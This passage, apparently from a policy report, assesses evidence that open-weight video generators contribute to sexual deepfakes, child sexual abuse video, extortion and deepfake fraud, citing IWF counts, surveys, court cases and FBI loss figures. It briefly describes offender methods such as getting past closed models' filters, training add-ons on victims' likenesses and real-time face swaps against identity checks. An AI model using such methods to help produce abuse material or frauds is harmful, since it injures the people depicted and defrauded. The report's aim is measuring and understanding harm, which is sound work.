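Sixty-one named accounts that had each posted at least five items made 4,981 items between them, about a fifth of the total. The busiest made 780. Some used their free work to advertise paid commissions elsewhere, and 17 of the 61 gave others technical advice. Some producers asked for the target's name and her relationship to the person making the request, which makes it easier to connect the clip to her. The concentration of production matters for judging open-weight models because one person who can run Wan at home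 can supply many others who can't.

Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Most did not depict real people. The researchers recruited only in communities that forbid non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but three participants disclosed that they had made it. Between them, the three had used nudify services, face swaps, fine-tuned models and ways around closed models' filters. They cited curiosity, boredom, standing in a community and money. None said they wanted to hurt anyone or talked about the harm to the people depicted.

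Nine of the 28 interviewees had tried making video, and they generally found it expensive and the results poor. The interviews took place between April and August 2025, when Wan 2.1 was already available. Half a year later, a third of the items on the board that Cui and colleagues studied were videos. The two groups are too different to establish a trend, but it seems that video was still a minority interest among hobbyists in mid-2025 and had become common in at least one abusive community by early 2026.

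Civitai let users post "bounties", small rewards for whoever made the image, clip or model they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of the requests for video, 69% were sexual, compared with 48% of all requests. Sexual requests paid $6.00 on average and others $5.30, so few people can have made a living this way, although some users also paid each other outside the system.

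Only 323 of the 4,847 requests asked for a deepfake of a real person, and 24 of those were openly sexual. Women were the targets in 289 of the 323. The count of 24 is probably too low, because a requester can ask for an ordinary-looking model of an actress and then use it to make sexual content, and because the researchers could check the most explicit requests only by their text. The data end a few weeks before Alibaba released Wan 2.1, so they show that the model met a demand for sexual video that already existed. This is one reason to doubt that everything made with Wan since then is additional harm.

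### Nudify apps move to video

Nudify apps began with still pictures. About two weeks after the US passed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against NCII, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reported that a growing number of these services could also turn a single photo into a short explicit video. Meta ran over 25,000 advertisements for nudify services in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. At least 4,431 advertisements that had appeared since 4 December promised to make a pornographic video from any photo. Some led to services that did not work as advertised, so the number of advertisements overstates the number of working tools.

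Nudify sites have a large audience, though estimates differ. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports more than 40 million unique visitors a month across 181 sites. Graphika's figure for 2023 was much lower, at 24 million, but the three lists contain different sites, and people who visit several sites may be counted more than once. Neither of the newer figures separates video from still images. Many of the sites offer a free first attempt, and some charge as little as $1 an image.

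Very little is known about which models these services use. Part of the supply chain that Kamachee and colleagues describe leads to such apps, and the apps have commercial reasons to use open-weight models. Someone who runs a downloaded model pays only for hardware, and no supplier can cut them off. The timing is also consistent with open-weight use, as video features spread within months of the release of HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1. But closed video services with weak filters were available in the same period, and an app can send its customers' requests to one of them through an API.

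Outsiders often can't tell which model a deepfake app runs. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, CIR, a British non-profit that investigates online abuse, describes the automated accounts (bots) that sell sexual deepfakes on the messaging service Telegram as storefronts, and says the deepfakes are often generated elsewhere. A bot can disappear and return under another name while the system behind it stays the same. To identify the model, an investigator would need access to the service's servers or payment records, or at least a reliable way to recognise a model from its output.

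### How many people are victims, and what it does to them

Surveys reach victims who never report anything. The most useful one for adults is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), for which Umbach, Henry, Beard and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. They found that 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes of them. The survey predates the current video models, so almost all the answers concern older tools.

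There are more figures for young people:

- In a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 by the child-safety organisation Thorn, 6% said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. For 11 countries together, UNICEF puts the number of child victims of sexual deepfakes at up to 1.2 million. Both figures appear in the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*.
- In Spain, one in five respondents to a Save the Children survey said it had happened to them before they were 18, according to Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.
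- Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school and 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" one. Hearing about a picture, or seeing one, is different from being in it.

Differences in the countries, the questions and the period covered could all contribute to the wide gap between 6% and one in five. As reported, none of the figures separates video from still images. Surveys are also a poor way to find out which tools were used, because victims usually see only the result and some never learn that it exists.

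Mink and colleagues cite research documenting post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide among victims. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on X, draws on earlier interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a wider category that includes genuine pictures shared without consent. It is reasonable to expect similar effects from a convincing fake, because viewers may believe it. Cui and colleagues assume that video does more damage than a still image because it is more realistic, but they did not study victims.

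### Bullying among pupils

Schools have reported pupils using nudify apps to make and share sexual images of classmates, most of them girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also cites a small study in which 17 US educators expressed growing concern. These cases usually involve still images, and the model behind the app is generally unknown, even when the app has been identified.

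The largest known cluster of school cases was in South Korea. In August 2024 it emerged that members of Telegram chat rooms, many of them organised around particular schools and universities, were sharing sexual deepfakes of girls and women they knew. Police arrested several hundred people over sexual deepfakes that year, most of them teenagers. These cases provide almost no evidence about the video generators in the usage study, because most of the material was manipulated still pictures and face swaps. Of the four model families over-represented in that study, only Stable Video Diffusion had been released when the cases emerged.

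In Britain, children under 18 can get help removing sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. It received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026. Not all of the fakes involved AI, since an ordinary photo editor can also put a face on another body. A child may make a report after bullying or extortion, or without ever learning who made the picture. The figure is a useful indication of how many children ask for help, but it is not firm evidence about video or any model.

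Pupils are less likely than other offenders to run an open-weight video generator themselves. Kamachee and colleagues note that many people who make NCII are minors with little technical skill, and an app that works from one photo is much easier for them than a home installation. If downloadable models contribute to school bullying, they probably do so mostly through such apps. Now that the apps offer video, pupils have very likely used them to make sexual deepfake videos, but confirming a case would require showing that the clip was generated and not a face swap.

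Bullying with altered footage isn't always sexual. For example, altered footage of arrests has circulated on TikTok. Because it starts from a real recording, it counts as edited footage unless someone shows that a model generated the scene. Women athletes are also at risk, because they have many public photographs and large audiences. Cui and colleagues group athletes with actors, singers and politicians, so their data include no separate count of athletes.

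### Extortion

In sexual extortion, someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. With a fake, the extortionist doesn't need a real intimate image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists blackmail among the harms people have caused with AI-generated content. By June 2023, the FBI was warning about it, after receiving reports from adults and children whose ordinary photos or videos had been turned into explicit material. Stability AI released Stable Video Diffusion five months after that warning, so the extortionists in those cases must have used other tools.

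In one of the best-known cases, a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky took his own life in February 2025 after an extortionist sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000. The image was a still rather than a video, and no one has publicly identified the tool used to make it.

Video generators may help extortionists less than one might expect. A short video, which can now be made from a single photo, might make a threat more frightening. But a still image is evidently enough to alarm a victim, and it is quicker and cheaper to produce in large numbers.

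### Grades for the three harms

The second column covers sexual deepfakes in any medium, and the third covers only generated video.

| Harm | Occurrence, any medium | Occurrence, generated video | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCII of adults | Recorded at scale | Recorded at scale | Open-weight tool inferred |
| Bullying among pupils | Recorded at scale | Shown possible | Tool unknown |
| Extortion | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible | Tool unknown |

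For NCII, the 8,203 videos are enough for the highest occurrence grade, even allowing for some errors. Attribution is stronger than for the other two harms, but it is graded only "inferred" because a detector's classification of a frame is circumstantial evidence. Model files from a producer's own computer would raise that grade.

The grade for bullying in any medium is based mainly on the South Korean arrests. The grade for video, "shown possible", is cautious, and one well-documented school case would change it. Extortion gets a lower grade in the second column because the accounts are warnings and individual cases, and there is no reliable count of how many involved AI. The FBI's reports may well number in the hundreds, and if they do, that grade is too low.

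## Child sexual abuse videos

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in Britain and many other countries, so academics cannot collect and count it as Cui and colleagues did with sexual deepfakes of adults. The best figures come from the IWF, one of the few organisations with legal permission to search for this material. Its analysts look at every item they count and decide whether it breaks UK law.

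IWF analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. They put 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most severe category in UK law, which includes rape and sadism, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives a total of 63,682 criminal videos of all kinds for 2025, so about 5% were AI-generated. The share among still images was 1%, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

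### How the IWF makes its count

The IWF takes reports from the public and also searches for material itself. In 2025 its analysts confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Of these, 491 reports, fewer than one in 600, contained realistic AI material. They yielded 8,029 images and videos, about 16 per report, so a few large collections could greatly change the annual total.

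The IWF warns that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The effect can be large. In one month of 2023, the IWF found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on a single dark web forum, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025). That is more than twice the number of AI items in the IWF's figures for all of 2025, although analysts judged only a minority of the 20,000 to be illegal.

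The small starting number also makes the rise look more dramatic. The IWF reports that Category A videos increased more than 550-fold, Category B more than 120-fold and Category C more than 180-fold. The 2025 counts were 2,233, 1,027 and 183, so the 13 videos from 2024 were probably split four, eight and one. A 550-fold increase from four videos is little guide to future growth.

The Japan Times (2025) reported that the IWF had found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, 78% of them in Category A. If the IWF did not later revise those figures, it found another 2,157 in the second half, 57% of them in Category A. The number of videos therefore rose by about two thirds between the two halves, while the share in the worst category fell. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a growing preference among offenders for the most extreme material. The half-year figures don't support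 that, though 57% is still well above the share for videos made without AI.

The count misses some AI videos. Analysts label an item as AI only when its source or metadata identifies it as such, so a convincing clip with neither can be counted as ordinary footage. Sometimes they can tell only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place. They also can't see what people keep on their own computers or share over encrypted networks. Thorn's research head calls any such figure "the tip of the iceberg" in *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (Gioino, 2026). The true share of AI among the videos the IWF sees is probably above 5%, and the undercount is likely to grow as the models improve.

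### From still images to video

The IWF's total for all AI items rose by 14% in 2025 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026), much less than its total for video. Subtracting the videos from each year's total shows that the number of stills fell by about a third.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
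| All AI items | 7,007 | 8,029 | no figure |

IWF analysts think that people who had been making stills moved to video as the technology became easier to get. The numbers are consistent with that explanation, but the IWF can't confirm it because it doesn't record who makes each image or video. Analysts may also have spent more time looking for video. And if stills became harder to recognise as AI, analysts would have counted more of them as photographs.

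The first figures for 2026 make it less likely that people simply switched from stills to video. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 AI stills in six months, 40% more than in all of 2025. (Pandey gives 4,512 stills for 2025, slightly fewer than the IWF's earlier 4,586, and doesn't explain the difference.) Either the people who took up video kept making stills, newcomers replaced them, or the 2025 dip was partly due to how the IWF found and labelled material.

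Those figures cover only still images, and the IWF does not appear to have published a count of AI videos for 2026. Nobody outside the organisation can therefore tell whether video has kept growing or how newer models have affected it. Two other sources give rougher evidence of the trend. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that helps people stop viewing abuse images, said the number of people using AI to view or make them had doubled in a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. In November 2026, Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* still described AI material as a small share of all child sexual abuse material.

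### Which tools offenders use

The IWF's video count includes both face swaps and fully generated videos, and the IWF does not publish separate totals for them. The first AI abuse videos its analysts saw, in early 2024, were face swaps that put a known victim's face into adult pornography. Soon afterwards they found a fully generated clip, which looked like a choppy series of photographs. During 2025, clips generated from text or from a picture became the main concern, and the later ones had several characters, changes of scene and generated sound. If only one in ten of the 3,443 videos were fully generated, that would be more than 340.

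The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run on the user's own computer and accept any request without moderation. Its analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, fearing that the company could trace them. Some forums ban people who try to make abuse material with these services. This is better evidence than an investigator's reasoning by elimination because it comes from the users themselves and includes their motive.

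However, this evidence is about an unusually careful group. People who join hidden forums and discuss how to avoid arrest are more likely than others to run a model at home. The IWF also describes numerous websites that turn one picture of a child into a sexual video, but it does not say which models they run. There are exceptions even on the forums. In January 2026 a member shared 16 images and said that Grok had made them. Analysts judged three to be criminal but could not verify that Grok was the tool used.

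The add-on files (LoRAs) that offenders trade are firmer evidence that they use open-weight models. In December 2025 IWF analysts examined a forum that offered 202 models, including some that reproduced the likeness of known victims and some for making video. A LoRA has to be attached to a model whose weights the user or their supplier can run, so a busy trade in LoRAs strongly suggests that many offenders use open-weight models. The IWF does not say how many of the 202 were for video, and most may well have been older add-ons for still images.

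The timing also points towards open-weight video generators. The IWF's figures imply that analysts found 11 AI videos in the second half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. HunyuanVideo came out in December 2024 and Wan 2.1 in February 2025. The IWF says that offenders took up the new open-source video models at once, but it says only that the models "may also have contributed" to the rise in its statistics. Closed video services improved over the same months, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

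Thorn gives the largest estimate of how many models offenders use to make child sexual abuse material. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads its data science work and is one of Ó Ciardha's co-authors, told Bloomberg that they use more than 500 open-source AI models, up from fewer than a dozen two years before. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the estimate from a Bloomberg feature published in October, which also describes dark web communities with hundreds of thousands of members.

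The figure of 500 must include modified versions and image models, because there are far fewer than 500 families of video generator. Tangermann does not explain how Thorn counted the models. If every fine-tuned variant counts as one, the figure could rise steeply even if the number of offenders stayed the same. It does show that offenders have far more models to choose from than before, and the 202 models on one forum make it believable. Tangermann's article needs care on other points too, since it repeats NCMEC's uncorrected figure of 1.5 million reports.

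### What arrests and prosecutions add

Files on a seized computer could identify the tool directly, but no prosecution that names an open-weight video generator appears to be on the public record. The cases that are known involve stills, other tools, or tools that nobody has named:

- In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, supported Operation Cumberland, in which authorities from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. The suspects belonged to a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. The IWF's account does not say what the group used to make it.
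- Hugh Nelson, whom a British court convicted in 2024, turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images with a commercial 3D-modelling program that had an AI function. He sold some of the results. The grade for his case is "other tool identified".
- Several US arrests concerned abuse material made with Grok, as Techdirt noted.
- In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of minors. This case involves an open-weight model, but the images were stills.

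Police seldom come across locally made clips, and American law may now make such discoveries rarer. *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the 7th Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment protects a person's private possession at home of AI-generated abuse material that shows no real person. Making or sharing such material is a separate question. If possession alone is not a crime, police in the states that court covers will have fewer grounds for searching the computers where a local model would be.

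### Harm when nobody abuses a child to make the video

Much AI abuse material shows real children. The IWF has followed the case of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained LoRAs on the old images and shared these models for free so that others can generate new ones. One offender shared fine-tuned models of 128 victims. Before generative AI, offenders could only copy or edit what the abuser had recorded, but these models let them depict victims in scenes that never happened, some of them worse than the original abuse.

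There is good evidence that the circulation of abuse images harms survivors. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates these AI tools. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI material produces a distinct pattern of trauma, but they consider it almost certain that the known harms persist when someone multiplies or alters a victim's images. This inference is reasonable because survivors fear being seen and recognised, and a convincing fake can cause both.

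Closed tools can revictimise people too. Jankowicz describes an August 2026 lawsuit in which a woman alleges that images of her childhood abuse got into Grok and that it now produces new ones. Open weights also let people train a model on a particular victim and share it.

Children who have not been abused before can also become victims. The IWF has received at least two AI clips from young people through Report Remove. In both cases, someone had apparently generated a sexual video from an ordinary selfie. These are confirmed cases of harm from image-to-video generation, though the model is unknown. The young people added no comments, so it is unclear whether the clips came from bullying, extortion or something else.

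AI-generated abuse material also makes it harder for investigators to protect other children. They have to work out whether each new image shows a child in danger now. They may leave a child with an abuser if they mistake real footage for AI, or spend days looking for a child who does not exist if they make the opposite mistake. Platforms find known abuse files by matching digital fingerprints, called hashes, but a newly generated scene has no earlier file to match, so platforms need classifiers that identify what an image shows. Offenders have also discussed using AI to change faces and surroundings in real footage so that police cannot identify anyone.

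The evidence for this burden comes mostly from people who do the work. Neither the IWF nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues give a figure for the hours lost or the rescues delayed. AI's small share of the material does not show that the burden is small, because once realistic fakes are common, investigators have to consider whether genuine footage is fake too. Defendants could also claim in court that a real recording is synthetic. The IWF says such defences are still limited in abuse cases.

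### The disputed link to contact offending

Researchers disagree about whether watching AI abuse material makes someone more likely to abuse a child in person. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways it might. Some users may become used to what they watch and look for something more extreme. Others, who have a sexual interest in children but have never acted on it, may start with AI material because it seems safe or legal, and lose their inhibitions over time. By contrast, the philosophers Moen and Sterri argued in 2018 that synthetic material involving no real child may not be harmful in itself and might prevent some offences by giving people another outlet.

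Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that AI material often does involve real children, through their likenesses or the training data. A public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion contained links to abuse images. They also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, in which a clinic controls the dose, because people use AI material on their own and can generate as much as they like. They do not rule out that some carefully controlled material, quite different from AI CSAM, could help certain people avoid offending.

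Surveys of people who view abuse material provide some evidence of escalation from viewing to seeking contact with children. In 2021, Protect Children Finland surveyed 5,171 users on the dark web, and 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. In a later study of 1,546 people, Insoll and colleagues found that those who viewed more abuse material, or more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact.

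These numbers are worrying, but they don't establish that viewing caused the contact. People who already intend to approach children may also watch more abuse material. The respondents chose to take part, and the surveys had no comparison group of similar people who did not view such material. The material was also almost entirely conventional.

Some population-level studies suggest the opposite. Diamond and colleagues, for example, found in 2011 that wider access to pornography, including child abuse images, in the Czech Republic coincided with fewer sexual offences against children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues object that this was a natural experiment, and that the many other changes in the country during those years could have affected the crime figures.

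The IWF says more definitely that AI material increases the risk of contact offending, and a senior officer at Britain's National Crime Agency says it "fuels and escalates offending". The IWF relies partly on the paper by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, but that paper cites earlier IWF reports for the claim that some offenders see AI images as a gateway to real ones, so the two are not independent confirmations. Nobody seems to have followed users of AI material over time, the kind of study most likely to help. Escalation remains plausible but unproven, and the claim that AI material prevents abuse has even less support. The harm to Olivia and to the young people in the selfie videos is the same whichever view is right.

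### Grades for child sexual abuse video

The occurrence grade is *recorded at scale* for both generated video and AI CSAM in general. Trained analysts examined 3,443 videos, and the total would have to be at least ten times too high for the true number to fall below the threshold.

The attribution grade is *open-weight tool inferred*. The forum warnings, the trade in LoRAs and the timing all support this grade, and together they are stronger evidence than the detector results used for sexual deepfakes of adults, but they don't connect particular videos to particular models. The IWF may already hold some of the missing evidence, because the metadata in an AI image sometimes records which model and add-ons its maker used. If video files carry the same information, a published count of the models recorded would be enough to raise the grade, even if it covered only the minority of files whose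 makers had not removed the metadata.

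## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud victims usually know how much they lost and whom they thought they were dealing with. They seldom know how the scammers made the fake, and many cases that journalists call deepfake fraud involve only a cloned voice or a few messages. Synthetic video also plays a different part in each of four kinds of fraud:

- Scammers who pose as a company executive use video to lend authority to a payment order. The call can be live or recorded.
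- In investment advertisements, a celebrity or official seems to recommend a scheme. Scammers make the clip in advance and show it to as many people as they can.
- In romance scams, the victim sooner or later asks for a video call. The scammer takes the call and uses software to change their own face while talking.
- Banks and other companies check customers' identities remotely by comparing live video of a face with an identity document. The fake has to match the document and get past software that looks for signs of a live person.

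Today's open-weight video generators are best suited to scam advertisements, because the videos don't have to respond to viewers and scammers can take as long as they like to make them.

### The Arup case

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Dezeen, a finance employee received a message about a "confidential transaction" that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was then invited to a video conference, where the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues. Construction Management reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, about US$25 million. The employee discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office.

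Baron Chan, the police officer who briefed reporters, said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake. He said the scammers had recorded the videos beforehand and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). People still often describe the case as a live deepfake. A later paper on identity checks, *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), cites it as evidence that real-time face swaps are a serious threat, but the police account doesn't support citing it that way.

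Reports differ on where the scammers got their material. Chan mentioned public video and audio from YouTube, while Construction Management says police referred to past video conferences. Both could be true if Arup had posted recorded meetings online. Private recordings would suggest that someone had accessed Arup's files, but Arup says its internal systems were not compromised.

Neither the police nor Arup has publicly named the tool. Arup said only that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The tool is unlikely to have been an open-weight video generator. Of the main open-weight families, only Stable Video Diffusion had been released by then, and it made silent clips a few seconds long. Real recordings altered with new faces or lip movements fit the police account much better.

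### Company frauds since Arup

The largest later case is still unproven. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that took about $129 million from companies around the world, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) Police in Spain and Britain have arrested the men, and the US is seeking their extradition.

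The scheme allegedly ran from 2024 to 2026 and targeted thousands of companies. An employee would get an email about a secret deal from someone posing as a chief executive, then a phone or video call, and then instructions to wire the money from someone posing as a lawyer. A British financial technology company lost $11.6 million and a Missouri hospital system lost $4.8 million, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars. Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026) describes an October 2024 case in which an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

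Video seems to have had a smaller role than the headlines imply. The defendants used AI to mimic the executive's voice and only "sometimes the image", according to the indictment as reported in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). One defendant allegedly played the lawyer himself, using a handwritten script. The prosecutors' release names no tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The $129 million is an alleged total for the whole scheme, and nobody has said how much of it depended on faking the executive's image.

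A large fraud against Fideuram, a private bank owned by Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, succeeded in February 2026 without any reported use of video. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, and heard an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice. About €95 million went abroad, and €36 million is still missing, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) lists WhatsApp messages, emails and the cloned voice as the scammers' methods. The chairman believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

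Scammers also used WhatsApp in a case from Singapore, where they posed as a firm's chairman and persuaded its chief executive to send $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). The scammers in these company frauds relied on seniority, secrecy and a plausible deal. A fake video may make such a story more convincing, but the Fideuram case shows that scammers can steal tens of millions without one.

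### Investment advertisements and romance scams

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a group that used deepfake videos to promote fake investments and government giveaways. By June 2024, Unit 42 had found hundreds of web domains promoting these campaigns, with an average of 114,000 visits each. The group used different languages and public figures for different audiences. These figures suggest how widely the group advertised, but they don't show how many people it defrauded, and they come from a company that sells security products.

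An advertisement of this kind needs only a familiar person talking to the camera. Scammers can take a real interview, replace the sound with a cloned voice and adjust the lip movements to match. They could instead use a video generator to make a new scene from a photo, and models such as H3 that also generate sound have made that easier. But viewers can't tell from the clip which method the scammers used, and investigators rarely report it.

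The evidence about the tools used in romance scams is better. In May 2026, 404 Media published a test of Haotian AI, the real-time deepfake program whose exposure Resemble AI covered. The investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, links the program to businesses that serve scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups run frauds on an industrial scale. The journalists concluded that its makers had probably built it on open-source face-swap tools. Customers were paying mainly for the technical support, which let people with few skills use the program.

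WIRED also investigated Haotian. According to Briefly's summary, *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams*, the program works with common messaging apps and has about 50 settings for details such as cheekbone size. Scammers used it in video chats to support romance and investment frauds. WIRED traced at least $3.9 million in payments to Haotian, close to 404 Media's estimate of over $4 million. The victims' losses are presumably much larger than these sums, which count only the sellers' earnings.

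Smaller operators use simpler equipment. Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation* quotes an earlier WIRED report on the "Yahoo Boys", a loose network of scammers, mostly in West Africa, who ran face-swapping apps on ordinary phones and laptops during live calls. Some of their fakes were obvious. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), based on an investigation with the Associated Press, describes larger operations: scam compounds across Southeast Asia that use AI tools to expand. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over romance scams that had taken about US$46 million, and said the group had used deepfakes on video calls.

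The face-swap code behind these scams is often free to download, so open release matters to this kind of fraud. But this code is older and simpler technology than the new video generators, and withholding their weights would not make it unavailable.

### Attacks on identity checks

Hong Kong police have also given one of the few public accounts of deepfakes used against identity checks. In 2023, a group used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and open or try to open 54 bank accounts. At least 20 times, it used a deepfake of the cardholder to deceive face recognition. Most other figures are percentages from the security industry, which don't show how many attacks there were or how many succeeded.

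Companies try to stop such attacks with liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some checks require the user to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face, because a face swap may distort at an unusual angle or when a hand covers part of it. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested which gestures help to expose a swap. In 108 live sessions, six people impersonated 24 identities with two freely available face-swap programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion.

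One public photo and a consumer graphics card were enough to run the swaps, which shows how little an attacker needs. But the experiment had only six performers and no victims, and it didn't test video generators.

### Why live calls favour face swaps

A face swap can keep up with a live conversation because the software only has to change the face in each frame. The scammer supplies the speech, timing, head movements and room. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), one method that needs only a single picture of the target took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of full-HD video. Lowering the resolution would have been enough to make it run in real time.

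Most video generators process a clip's frames together, so they can't show the first frame until the whole clip is nearly finished. On a gaming graphics card, even the small Wan 2.2 model can be more than 100 times too slow for a live video call.

Some open-weight generators are much faster. According to *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), Lightricks' LTX-Video can make five seconds of video in two seconds on an Nvidia H100, an expensive data-centre card. That is faster than playback but still awkward for conversation, because if a victim asks a question, the scammer has to work out an answer and then wait for a whole new clip to match it.

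Models that generate frames in order can reduce this delay. In October 2025 the company Krea released the weights of a model derived from Wan 2.1 that accepts a webcam feed. By Krea's figures, it makes about 11 frames a second on a single B200, another data-centre card, compared with 24 to 30 for an ordinary video call. The technical barrier was falling before 2026, and a scam compound could afford to rent the hardware. Yet none of the police statements, charges or investigations above mentions a real-time open-weight generator. The most likely explanation is that scammers have little reason to switch, because face swaps are cheaper, run on ordinary computers and already work. Investigators might also mistake a generated face for a swapped one, so some cases may have gone unrecognised.

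### What the official loss figures measure

The most useful official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. The table compares AI-linked losses with total losses for three types of fraud. "Business email compromise" is the FBI's name for frauds in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

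| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The FBI sorts these losses by type of fraud, not by medium, so complaints about chatbot messages and fake videos both count as AI-linked. According to ASIS International, the FBI says investment scammers use AI-made videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives, but the table does not show how much of the $632 million involved video. Romance scams that end in a false investment could also be counted as either romance or investment fraud.

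SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI says the figure may understate the problem, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims who never suspect AI won't mention it. The New York indictment gives this view some support, since one group allegedly took $129 million in about two years, more than four times what the FBI linked to AI in business email compromise in 2025. The two figures cover different periods and countries, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many companies don't mention AI when they report a fraud. Some victims could also blame AI wrongly, since the AI label depends on what they write in their reports.

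The FBI's figures cover only complaints made to one American agency, so they don't give a worldwide total. The FBI released the 2025 figures in April 2026 and will probably not release the 2026 figures before spring 2027. Until then, losses in individual cases are the best evidence for 2026.

### Whether people can spot a generated video

In experiments, most people do only a little better than chance at telling generated video from real video. In November 2025, for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half the clips were real, and the rest came from the closed generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

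Before they started, participants predicted that they would get about 62% right on average, which was almost exactly the group's actual average. But they overrated their standing relative to other people by an average of 12.8 percentile points. People who used AI more, or who rated their own AI literacy higher, tended to be more overconfident. An employee's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they will notice a fake.

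Sarfraz and colleagues ran a smaller test that included open-weight models. They asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips, half of them real, and overall accuracy was 60%. The results for each source were:

| Source of the clips | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Real footage | 64% |
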